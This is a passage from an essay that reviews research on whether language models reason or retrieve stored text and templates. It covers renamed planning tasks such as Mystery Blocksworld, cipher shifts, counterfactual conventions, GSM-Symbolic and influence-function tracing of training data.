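Domingos draws a testable conclusion, that networks should get worse quickly as inputs move away from the nearest training example. But he says inputs far apart in ordinary terms can be close under the path kernel, like the peaks of a sine wave. Two addition problems with no digits in common might be close in the same way, so the theorem doesn't predict which problems a model will fail until someone computes the kernel for that model. Courtois and colleagues did so for small networks, which solved the simplest tasks perfectly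 but could not extrapolate far on harder ones, such as recovering a shape from its boundary.

Genuine kernel machines, whose weights are fixed, can also learn rules. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task in which most training labels follow a hidden rule and the rest are random, like irregular verbs among regular ones. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels, without knowing which labels are random. With enough spare capacity, a single kernel machine can do both, although for many kernels the settings that are best for learning the rule make recall worse. Calling a model a kernel machine therefore doesn't imply that it only memorizes.

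### What counts as interpolation

Chollet's argument that models achieve only local generalization depends on the premise that they interpolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested a common definition of interpolation, which requires a new point to lie in the convex hull of the training data. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

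In high dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull of the training points. The paper uses a 1988 theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions, under which a new point is likely to fall in the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. As a rough guide, that means about 10¹³ points in 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ in 200. The researchers also used a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to turn images into lists of 512 numbers. When they kept ten of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell within the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that current models extrapolate almost all the time and that extrapolation does not prevent good performance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already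 noted that generalizing from high-dimensional data requires extrapolation under this definition.

On this definition, "it only interpolates" is false of nearly every neural network, including ones that only recognize digits. The argument is therefore a poor refutation of Chollet, who would not say that a digit recognizer reasons. His claim also concerned a curved surface of examples, and points on a curved surface need not be averages of their neighbours. For example, the arc between two points on a circle lies off the straight line that joins them.

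In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tested this objection on small image classifiers. He used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and rebuild it, to reduce the activity of a 128-neuron layer to a few numbers. Eight numbers, or even four, preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. Closeness to the training images predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, and this pattern was stronger in better models.

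Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create a false appearance of interpolation. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies between the others, but some seem to in a two-dimensional plot. Bonnasse-Gahot's method partly addresses this concern, because the classifiers still worked when given activity rebuilt from the compressed numbers.

Whether a model interpolates therefore depends on the space in which someone measures. A new addition problem can be treated as a pair of numbers, which is a point on a plane, and it then lies inside the convex hull of the training data once those data include the most extreme pairs. The same problem almost certainly lies outside the hull if it is treated as a string of tokens, which a network represents with thousands of numbers. To test Chollet's premise, researchers would have to choose a space and a measure of distance in advance. The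 model's internal space is a risky choice because training places inputs that the model treats alike close together. Closeness there may partly reflect the model's success, just as a task may seem familiar only because the model solves it. Such measurements on image classifiers also cannot settle the matter for language models.

### How far n-gram rules go

Researchers can test more directly whether simple statistics of a language model's training text reproduce its predictions. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4. He compared its predictions with those of rules that look at up to seven preceding tokens. Each rule keeps some of those tokens, ignores some and treats others as wildcards, then predicts the token that most often followed that pattern in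 the training data. After "Roxy loved to", for example, both the model and one of the rules predict "play", although the story continues with "climb".

On stories the model had not seen, the best rule for each prediction agreed with the model's top choice 78% of the time, or 79% with a different way of choosing the best rule. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. These figures are weaker support for calling a language model an n-gram model on steroids than they appear, because Nguyen picked the best of up to 378 rules after seeing each prediction. A single standard method, which uses the longest preceding run of up to seven tokens found in the training data, agreed only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen calls his rules a description and not an explanation, because they don't specify in advance which rule will apply. Defenders of the approximate retrieval view have the same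 problem if they name a template only after a model succeeds.

He also found that the model's predictions matched short rules early in training and moved toward longer ones later. He thinks current models go well beyond such rules, since writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics takes more than matching tokens. He speculates, though, that they might apply similar rules to categories of words, which would be closer to Chollet's templates than to n-grams.

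*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that transformers can represent any n-gram model, but finds that they learn n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than methods based on counting do.

### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that models can have the same test loss, the average penalty for their predictions on new text of the same kind as the training data, and still behave very differently on other text. The training objective therefore doesn't establish what some sceptics conclude from it, that a model trained only to predict the next token can't have learned to reason. Nor does it establish the conclusion of some enthusiasts that a model that predicts so well must have learned the rules behind the text.

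Reizinger and colleagues use a toy language of strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb", which obey two rules. The numbers of a's and b's match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never appears in the training or test data, and test loss does not depend on how a model completes it. A model that still follows the first rule would add two more b's. The trained transformers followed the first rule on such prompts 43.7% of the time, compared with 0% before training. Reizinger and colleagues also trained one model with extra examples that encouraged this behaviour and another with examples that discouraged it. Both reached the same test loss as the original, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

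The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The training objective doesn't imply Chollet's claim that models fail on truly new tasks, so the claim must rest on a premise about the inductive bias of transformers. The toy result shows that a model can apply one part of a learned pattern after the prompt has broken another. This doesn't refute Chollet, because he could say that the model stored a matching procedure and applied it to a strange prompt.

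They proved a similar result about learning from examples in the prompt, the ability Patel pointed to in the Kalamang case. For an idealized kind of training text, they took a model that learns the right answer from enough examples and constructed another that gives the wrong answer but has a test loss as close to the first model's as they liked. The second model differs only on a few sequences that end in long prompts of this type, and these sequences are so rare that the loss hardly changes.

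### Memories that contain more than their data

Retrieval has a literal mathematical counterpart in transformers. An associative memory, such as the networks John Hopfield described in 1982, completes a stored pattern when given part of it. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) notes that attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, is formally equivalent to such a network's update rule. But attention retrieves information from the prompt, so the equivalence doesn't show that an answer came from the training data. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* proposes a fuller model, in which attention passes information through a narrow channel to a separate associative memory.

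Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, uses associative memory to explain how storage can turn into generalization in diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise. With little training data, such a model stores each example separately. Once the data exceed its capacity, it begins to produce spurious patterns that match no training example, and with still more data it produces a continuous range of new samples. This agrees with what Morris and colleagues found, though producing new samples of a familiar kind is still local generalization in Chollet's sense.

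Associative memory is usually described as holding only the links it has seen, like a list of which railway stations are next to each other. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found that transformers can store something more like a map, which also shows how far apart two stations are when they aren't next to each other. They call this geometric memory.

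Their test used a network of points with many separate branches running out from a centre. A transformer memorized every pair of neighbouring points and practised giving the route from the centre to the ends of some branches. The researchers then asked it for routes to the ends of other branches. Choosing the right branch at the start is the hard part, because a model that can only look up neighbours has to trace the whole route back from the end. Learning to chain that many lookups without guidance at each step should take time that grows exponentially with the length of the branch, but the model succeeded even on very large networks. In its internal representation, points on the same branch lay close together, although training had paired only neighbours.

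This undermines the assumption that a model can retrieve only what someone put into its training data. The data contained the route only as separate links, and the model combined them while storing them. Kambhampati could still call this approximate retrieval, and the researchers describe recall from geometric memory as approximate and say it may produce false associations. Chollet could point out that the model had practised the same kind of task on other branches. So far, the evidence for this kind of reasoning from memory comes from symbolic puzzles, and results in natural language have been mixed.

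## Experiments that rename or alter familiar tasks

Researchers can test how much a model depends on familiar material by taking a task it does well, replacing the names, numbers or conventions while keeping the logic the same, and comparing its scores on the two versions. The scores should be equal if the model works only from the logic, and lower on the altered version if it finds answers through familiar words or cases.

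Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, trace the idea of disguising names to Drew McDermott, who put problems with disguised names into the 1998 International Planning Competition. He wanted to check that the competing programs would work on any planning problem and didn't depend on knowledge of particular ones. Conventional planning programs treat names as arbitrary labels, so the disguise makes no difference to them. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and their co-authors gave language models the same test.

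### Blocksworld and its renamed version

In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. It can pick a block up from the table, put one down, stack the block it holds on another, or unstack one block from another. Suppose block B sits on block C and the goal is to have C on B. The plan is to unstack B, put it down, pick up C and stack it on B.

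Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules and changes the words. "Unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack" and "stack" becomes "overcome". "Object b craves object c" means that B is on C, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The same plan is now to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. The prompt lists what each action requires and changes, so it contains everything a solver needs.

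PlanBench, a group of planning tests that Kambhampati's group has maintained since 2022, has a standard set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and 600 renamed ones. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems and one of the renamed ones. When they used random strings as names, it solved none. They concluded that its successes probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning "should be robust to name change".

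Their other measurements make the retrieval explanation more convincing. They gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planning program that starts from a faulty plan and repairs it. On ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 starting from an empty one. On the renamed version, it needed 16.1 and 15.8. GPT-4's plans were therefore a useful approximation when the names were familiar and no help when they weren't, as one would expect if the model retrieved rough plans using familiar words. The researchers also had a checking program point out the errors in GPT-4's failed plans for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 ordinary problems it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 renamed ones.

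In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) added a translation to the renamed prompt, explaining, for example, that "harmony" means an empty hand and "craves" means "is on top of". If the strange names had merely hidden a stored template, the translation should have made it available again. But GPT-4 scored only 10%, compared with 35% on the ordinary version. It had to translate the problem, plan, and translate the plan back, and it apparently could not do these steps reliably in sequence. This fits Kambhampati's claim that models know the facts but cannot assemble them better than it fits the idea that the names alone caused the failure.

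Besides removing familiarity, renaming could mislead a model, because words like "attack" and "pain" (the new term for holding a block) already have other meanings. Google's safety filter blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers to the renamed problems as possibly dangerous, presumably because of this vocabulary. Random strings avoid this problem but create another, since the model must copy names such as "tv30k33pzoulq16w" exactly and keep them apart.

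### Fine-tuning as retrieval

Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems. The fine-tuned model solved 122 of the 600 test problems, whereas the original model solved 6 with one worked example in the prompt. The researchers considered this a limited gain. In his Communications of the ACM column, Kambhampati acknowledged that more data and effort might well raise the score, but he would still attribute any gain to retrieval.

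He may be right about a particular model, but the claim needs its own test. Researchers could fine-tune a model on ordinary Blocksworld and then give it the renamed version or a different planning problem. If the model failed, it had probably learned solutions tied to the familiar wording. If it succeeded, a defender of the retrieval view would have to say that the model had stored a general planning procedure, and retrieval would no longer contrast clearly with planning.

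Kambhampati has since extended the idea to reasoning models. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, describe post-training as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", because the model learns to produce directly what a checking program previously had to pick out. As part of this account, they predict that a model trained on problems of one size quickly loses its ability to make good guesses at larger sizes. This prediction is better than the earlier remark because an experiment could show it to be false.

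### From near zero to a small drop

Language models before OpenAI's o1-preview solved fewer than a tenth of the renamed Blocksworld problems, however well they did on the ordinary ones. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, solved 376 of the 600 ordinary problems and 5 of the renamed ones. In September 2024, o1-preview solved 587 ordinary problems and 317 renamed ones. DeepSeek's R1 later solved 582 and 256.

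Since PlanBench had been public for two years, o1-preview might have seen the renamed vocabulary in training. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore wrote a new version with random strings and a more precise prompt, and o1-preview solved 224 problems. It also did worse on disguised versions of a second planning problem, Logistics, in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 94% of 200 ordinary problems and 52% of freshly disguised ones.

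By the 2023 standard, o1-preview was not reasoning, because it lost nearly half its successes when the names were changed. Yet both 2024 papers describe earlier language models as approximate retrievers and o1 as a model apparently trained to be an "approximate reasoner". The researchers had in effect switched from asking whether the score fell to asking whether the renamed score was well above zero, which is a reasonable but different criterion. In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues were more guarded, writing that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models depend little enough on the content of their pretraining data to count as more than approximate retrievers.

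These results are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which has since been revised to include a 2026 model. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight planning domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is a type of problem with its own objects and actions, such as running an elevator or painting floor tiles. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string, gave each model one attempt at each problem without any tools, and checked the plans with a program.

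| Model | Test | Ordinary names | Renamed | Renamed score as a share of ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench Blocksworld (600) | 210 | 1 | 0.5% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench Blocksworld (600) | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | PlanBench Blocksworld (600) | 582 | 256 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Eight domains (360) | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Eight domains (360) | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | Eight domains (360) | 205 | 152 | 74% |
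| Gemini 3 Pro | Eight domains (360) | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Eight domains (360) | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more with ordinary names and about as many with random ones. This rules out the stored-text reading for these tasks, because no training document could contain plans for new problems whose names are random strings. Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

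Corrêa and his co-authors looked for signs of template retrieval in the intermediate text that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. The model often identified a domain from its structure alone, recognizing the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, although every name was random. It did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. If recognizing a domain gave the model access to a stored solution method, its score should have held up better in the four it recognized. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. The researchers conclude that recall of known domains doesn't fully explain the model's ability.

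This doesn't rule out templates. A model might use a learned method without naming the domain it came from. On Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal, a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks. Corrêa and colleagues also found that models did particularly well in domains with repetitive action patterns. Someone who favors the stored-template reading could say that the model had stored a few general methods such as these and learned to apply them carefully.

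Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on 40 Blocksworld problems, replacing none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and relation names with meaningless tokens. It solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 problems respectively. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or impossible actions as more names changed. The decline looks gradual, though the sample is too small to establish the shape of the curve. A gradual decline is consistent with Chollet's picture of a continuous store of programs, and also with the simpler idea that a solver makes more mistakes as the text gets harder to read.

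### Why a cipher gets harder with a larger shift

Chollet argues that a model's failure on a Caesar cipher with a shift of nine shows memorization. His argument assumes that a larger shift doesn't make the problem more complex. For that reason, he told Patel, the size of the shift "would not matter at all" if a model could work out the algorithm.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had already studied these ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They reasoned that a system trained to predict Internet text should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. A shift of 13 is more than a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12, because people use it to hide spoilers and jokes. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 as "Well, it was not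 exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the same sentence shifted by 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Rarity also affected performance on tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It correctly translated sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin 42% of the time, and into a rare form 23% of the time. These results support Chollet's claim that familiarity matters when complexity is equal.

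GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the correct answer was. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it reversed lists of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. The procedure was the same in each comparison, so having the right template can't explain the gap. The gap arises because training on likely text pulls the model toward likely answers. McCoy and colleagues predicted this effect from the training objective before testing for it, as Lakatos required of a progressive theory.

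In 2024 the same researchers tested o1 in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* o1 did far better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it used more intermediate tokens when the answer was improbable.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), by Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy, separates several explanations that Chollet's example conflates. The researchers had models decode single words in a shift cipher, writing out the steps one letter at a time. If a model has memorized particular shifts, its accuracy should jump at common ones such as 13. If it is carrying out the steps but sometimes makes mistakes, its accuracy should fall steadily as the shift grows.

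Suppose a model decodes a shift cipher by moving each letter back one place at a time and makes a mistake on 1% of moves. A five-letter word takes 15 moves at a shift of three and 45 at a shift of nine, so the chance of making no mistakes is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%, at three and 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64%, at nine. A model that has the general algorithm but executes it imperfectly will therefore do worse at nine than at three. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so accuracy should recover at the largest shifts if the model can move letters in either direction.

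GPT-4 showed both patterns. Its accuracy fell with the number of steps and recovered at the largest shifts, but it also jumped at 13 and was higher for likely words than for unlikely ones. Prabhakar and her co-authors concluded that the model combined memorization with a noisy, probabilistic kind of genuine reasoning. This counts against Chollet's inference from the shift of nine, since lower accuracy there doesn't show that a model lacks the general rule. It also counts against his textbook claim that success has nothing to do with complexity, because the number of steps affected accuracy even among shifts that are all rare. He could reply that he would expect imperfect execution from a smooth curve that approximates an exact rule.

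### Other conventions and other numbers

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the conventions of eleven tasks instead of their names. One task was addition in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 48 makes 84 instead of 83. Others involved chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped, and a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero. The researchers also asked simple control questions to check whether the model had understood the changed convention.

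Models usually did better than chance under the changed conventions but consistently worse than under the usual ones. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 11 is no harder in principle than base 16, so familiarity again seems to explain the difference. But the models got some answers right in the unfamiliar bases, which the stored-text reading doesn't explain well. The experiment was not designed to show whether the models adapted a nearby template, as a defender of the stored-template reading can say, or understood carrying and made mistakes, as a critic can say.

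A similar dispute surrounds GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. Patel gave Chollet the example of finding how many students in a class of 30 are not 11, 12 or 13 years old if a tenth are 11, a fifth are 12 and a third are 13. The answer is 30 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 11. Patel said that models solved about 95% of such problems. Chollet replied that GSM8K is a memorization benchmark because a model could solve it by memorizing a finite set of reasoning patterns and reapplying them.

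If models store solution templates, as Chollet argues, changing the numbers in a problem should make no difference, because a template has slots for them. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned GSM8K problems into templates and generated many versions with different names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version, and they generally fell when only the numbers changed. This fits the view that models store text better than the view that they store templates, since a model that has seen the original question may partly recall its answer. Harder arithmetic could also contribute if the new numbers are larger.

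The researchers also added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points among the weaker models and by much less, though still substantially, for o1-preview. A model that follows the structure of a problem should ignore the remark, whereas one that matches problems to patterns may use every number. This alteration bears more directly on reasoning than the others in the paper, because the solver has to notice which information matters as well as recognize the problem. But school pupils also tend to use every number in a word problem, so the comparison with people matters here too.

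### People also depend on content

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a test of logic in the 1960s. Four cards show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Few people get it right. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of the problem in which the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. About three quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person.

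The two problems have the same logical form, so if reasoning must be robust to name changes, most of those students weren't reasoning. Chollet could accept this conclusion, since he holds that people routinely mix pattern matching with reasoning. It is harder to accept for anyone who takes a drop in a model's score as proof that the model does not reason. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that language models have similar weaknesses to people on such problems and do better when the content agrees with real-world knowledge.

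*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) compares Mystery Blocksworld to the wug test, which Jean Berko devised in 1958. She showed children a picture of an invented creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and asked them to complete a sentence that needed the plural. Many said "wugs", so they must have learned a rule for plurals and not just a list. A solver that plans correctly with nonsense names has likewise not merely memorized the ordinary wording. Failure is harder to interpret, because Berko put one new word in an otherwise familiar sentence, while Mystery Blocksworld renames every action and relation at once.

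Valmeekam and colleagues tested people only on ordinary Blocksworld, where 39 of 50 produced a valid plan. Most people would probably be slower and make more mistakes on the renamed version, though someone with paper and plenty of time could translate the terms and then solve it in the ordinary way. A comparison would therefore have to control how much time and writing people and models are allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more intermediate text on renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

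### How small a drop would count against the view

Neither Kambhampati nor Chollet has given a figure for the drop in performance in the essays, papers and interview discussed so far. The closest is the 2023 statement that reasoning should be robust to name change, which taken literally means performance should not drop at all. But that is a standard for reasoning, and it doesn't specify what result would show that a model is not retrieving.

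A performance drop of any size, even zero, could not by itself refute the stored-template reading, because the reading predicts a drop only if we also assume that new names block retrieval. Gemini 3.1 Pro can recognize Sokoban from its structure, which suggests that this assumption fails for at least some models. A defender can give up the assumption and keep the reading.

But if a large drop makes the retrieval view more likely, the absence of a drop must make it less likely, because evidence cannot favour a hypothesis whichever way it turns out. Defenders who cited GPT-4's fall from 210 to 1 as support therefore have to accept Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 245 to 231 as evidence against the view. They could say that it is weak evidence, but then the GPT-4 result was also weaker evidence about retrieval in general than they claimed.

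Gemini's drop of 3.9 percentage points may be close to the smallest the test can detect. If the two sets of attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of that size. A proper calculation would compare results on each problem, since the two sets contain the same problems under different names. GPT-5's drop of 14.7 points is about four standard errors and almost certainly real.

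A better threshold would be how much people's scores drop on the same problems when the names change. Researchers could give one group the ordinary version and another the renamed version, with the same time limit and unlimited scratch paper. If the model's score fell no more than people's did, its dependence on names would not be a reason to say that it retrieves while people reason. To test whether the model relies on stored templates, researchers would also have to change the rules of the problem so that no familiar method would solve it.

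## Tracing answers back to the training data

Renaming a task shows that an answer depends on familiar material but doesn't identify that material. A more direct test of retrieval is to find the training documents that an answer depends on and read them. They should contain the answer if the stored-text reading is right, or show the method applied to other values if the stored-template reading is right. Finding these documents exactly would require removing each training document in turn, retraining the model and checking whether the answer changes. Retraining a large model millions of times is too expensive, so researchers estimate each document's effect instead.

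### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how much a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The statistician Frank Hampel developed the idea in 1974. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues working with the AI company Anthropic, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

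Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average penalty on the training text as low as possible. Suppose that one document z gets a little extra weight, ε. The lowest point then shifts, and the parameters move with it at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which the penalty on z rises fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. H, called the Hessian, is a table of numbers describing how sharply the total penalty curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement small where the rest of the data hold the parameters firmly in place and larger where they don't. To find the effect on a particular answer, researchers overlap this movement with ∇f, the gradient of the answer's log-probability:

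influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making it about 2.7 times as likely.

A model with one parameter illustrates the method. If it is trained to predict nine numbers with the smallest squared error, its prediction is their average, say 10. The formula estimates that adding a tenth number, 20, would raise the prediction by 10/9, or about 1.11. The actual new average is 11, a rise of 1. The estimate is slightly too high because the formula is a linear approximation around the trained model.

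Researchers can compute the score for any network, as they can with Domingos's path kernel, so only the content of the high-scoring documents can help them decide whether a model retrieves.

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore treated the network's layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of H with two much smaller tables. They also left out the attention parameters. In their checks, the approximation was about as accurate as the standard method, which is far slower.

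A more basic problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a single lowest point of the loss, whereas developers stop training large models before that. Earlier researchers had found that influence functions poorly matched the results of actually retraining modern networks. The method instead approximates a more local change, in which the document gains weight while a penalty keeps the parameters and predictions close to their present values. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. If a document helped a model learn a general algorithm, the document's score might not reflect that.

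Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the scores by retraining a model on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading comprehension, removed the examples with the highest influence scores, and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random examples. This supports the method for fine-tuning data, but not necessarily for the much larger pretraining data.

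### From shared words to shared methods

Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million training passages for most of their analyses. For the eight answers whose scores they plotted, no passage had an influence above 1, and few scored above 0.1. Each answer contained far more information than one such passage could supply, so they concluded that many passages had contributed to each answer. Influence was still concentrated, with the top 1% of passages accounting for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence in a 22-billion-parameter model.

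The results were different for famous quotations. When a model continued the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 passages all contained nearly identical text. In ordinary answers, the researchers found no clear case of a model copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. That finding is more informative because the Gettysburg Address result shows that the method can detect plain copying, though the researchers allowed that models might have memorized text in subtler ways.

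The most influential passages differed greatly with model size. One GSM8K question asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. For a model with 810 million parameters, one of the most influential passages came from a legal dispute about clips that should have held up an elevator car. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the second most influential passage was about adding up how many friends each of four girls had and working out averages. The smaller model had apparently matched the word "clips", while the larger one drew on text containing similar arithmetic.

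Grosse and colleagues also asked the models to complete a binary search, a program that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, after replacing its informative names with letters such as A, B and C. For the small model, a top-ranked passage merely repeated those letters. For the largest, after the researchers filtered out passages that looked spurious, the third-ranked passage was a binary search written in another programming language with ordinary names. The method therefore seems to have been available despite the changed names, which bears on the assumption that new names block retrieval. The researchers chose the passage because it was interesting, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

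Another finding supports the retrieval view more clearly. Passages helped a model complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington" when they mentioned the office before the name, but had almost no influence when the order was reversed. Someone who learns that Washington was the first president can usually recall the name from the office or the office from the name, so the result looks more like recall triggered by a cue than like knowledge of a fact.

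### Answers for facts, methods for arithmetic

Ruis and colleagues built their study around the difference between retrieval and reasoning. They expected a retrieved answer to depend heavily on a few specific training documents. If the model had instead learned a general method, they expected many documents to contribute a little each, and the same documents to matter for different questions of the same type.

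Ruis and colleagues studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope questions and linear equations to solve for x. Chollet uses linear equations as his example of a stored template, so the study comes close to testing his account, though Ruis and colleagues didn't design it to do so.

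| What the influential documents contained | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For the slope questions, the influential documents included a JavaScript function that computes (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and a multiple-choice exercise whose correct option was the same formula. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, although each had different numbers. This correlation was rare between factual questions, or between reasoning questions of different types. Ruis and colleagues suspected that the slope questions might just look alike, so they repeated the analysis with similarly worded questions that needed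 no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared.

After adjusting for how much information each answer contained, the researchers found that individual documents had less influence, on average, on the reasoning answers than on the factual ones. Code was prominent among the influential documents for reasoning, and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange appeared among them ten times as often as expected from its share of the data.

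However, one measurement showed that in the larger model, the most influential documents accounted for a bigger share of the total influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. This complicates the argument of Ruis and colleagues, who had taken a wide spread of influence as the mark of general reasoning. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread out the influence on factual answers, but they also say the finding may be noise.

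The sample's size is a more serious limitation. If the full training set ran to trillions of tokens, as is common, the researchers examined a fraction of a percent of it. The models might rely on rare documents containing the answers that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues reply that the high-scoring documents were clearly relevant and that some answers were in the sample but had little influence. The evidence for the second point comes mainly from the arithmetic questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500. They found only three such steps for the slope questions and equations together, so those questions provide little evidence about whether answers in the sample were influential. They also argue that subtracting and multiplying small numbers is too common for a model to have learned it only from rare documents, which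 seems right.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval". That is true if retrieval means fetching an answer, and the result is considerable evidence against the stored-text reading. But the process they describe is close to the stored-template reading. The influence of documents also carried over between questions of the same type but mostly not to other types. This fits the stored-template reading, since a general ability to reason might have drawn on the same documents for every type. The study contains no evidence about whether the models can build new procedures, because the researchers chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80%.

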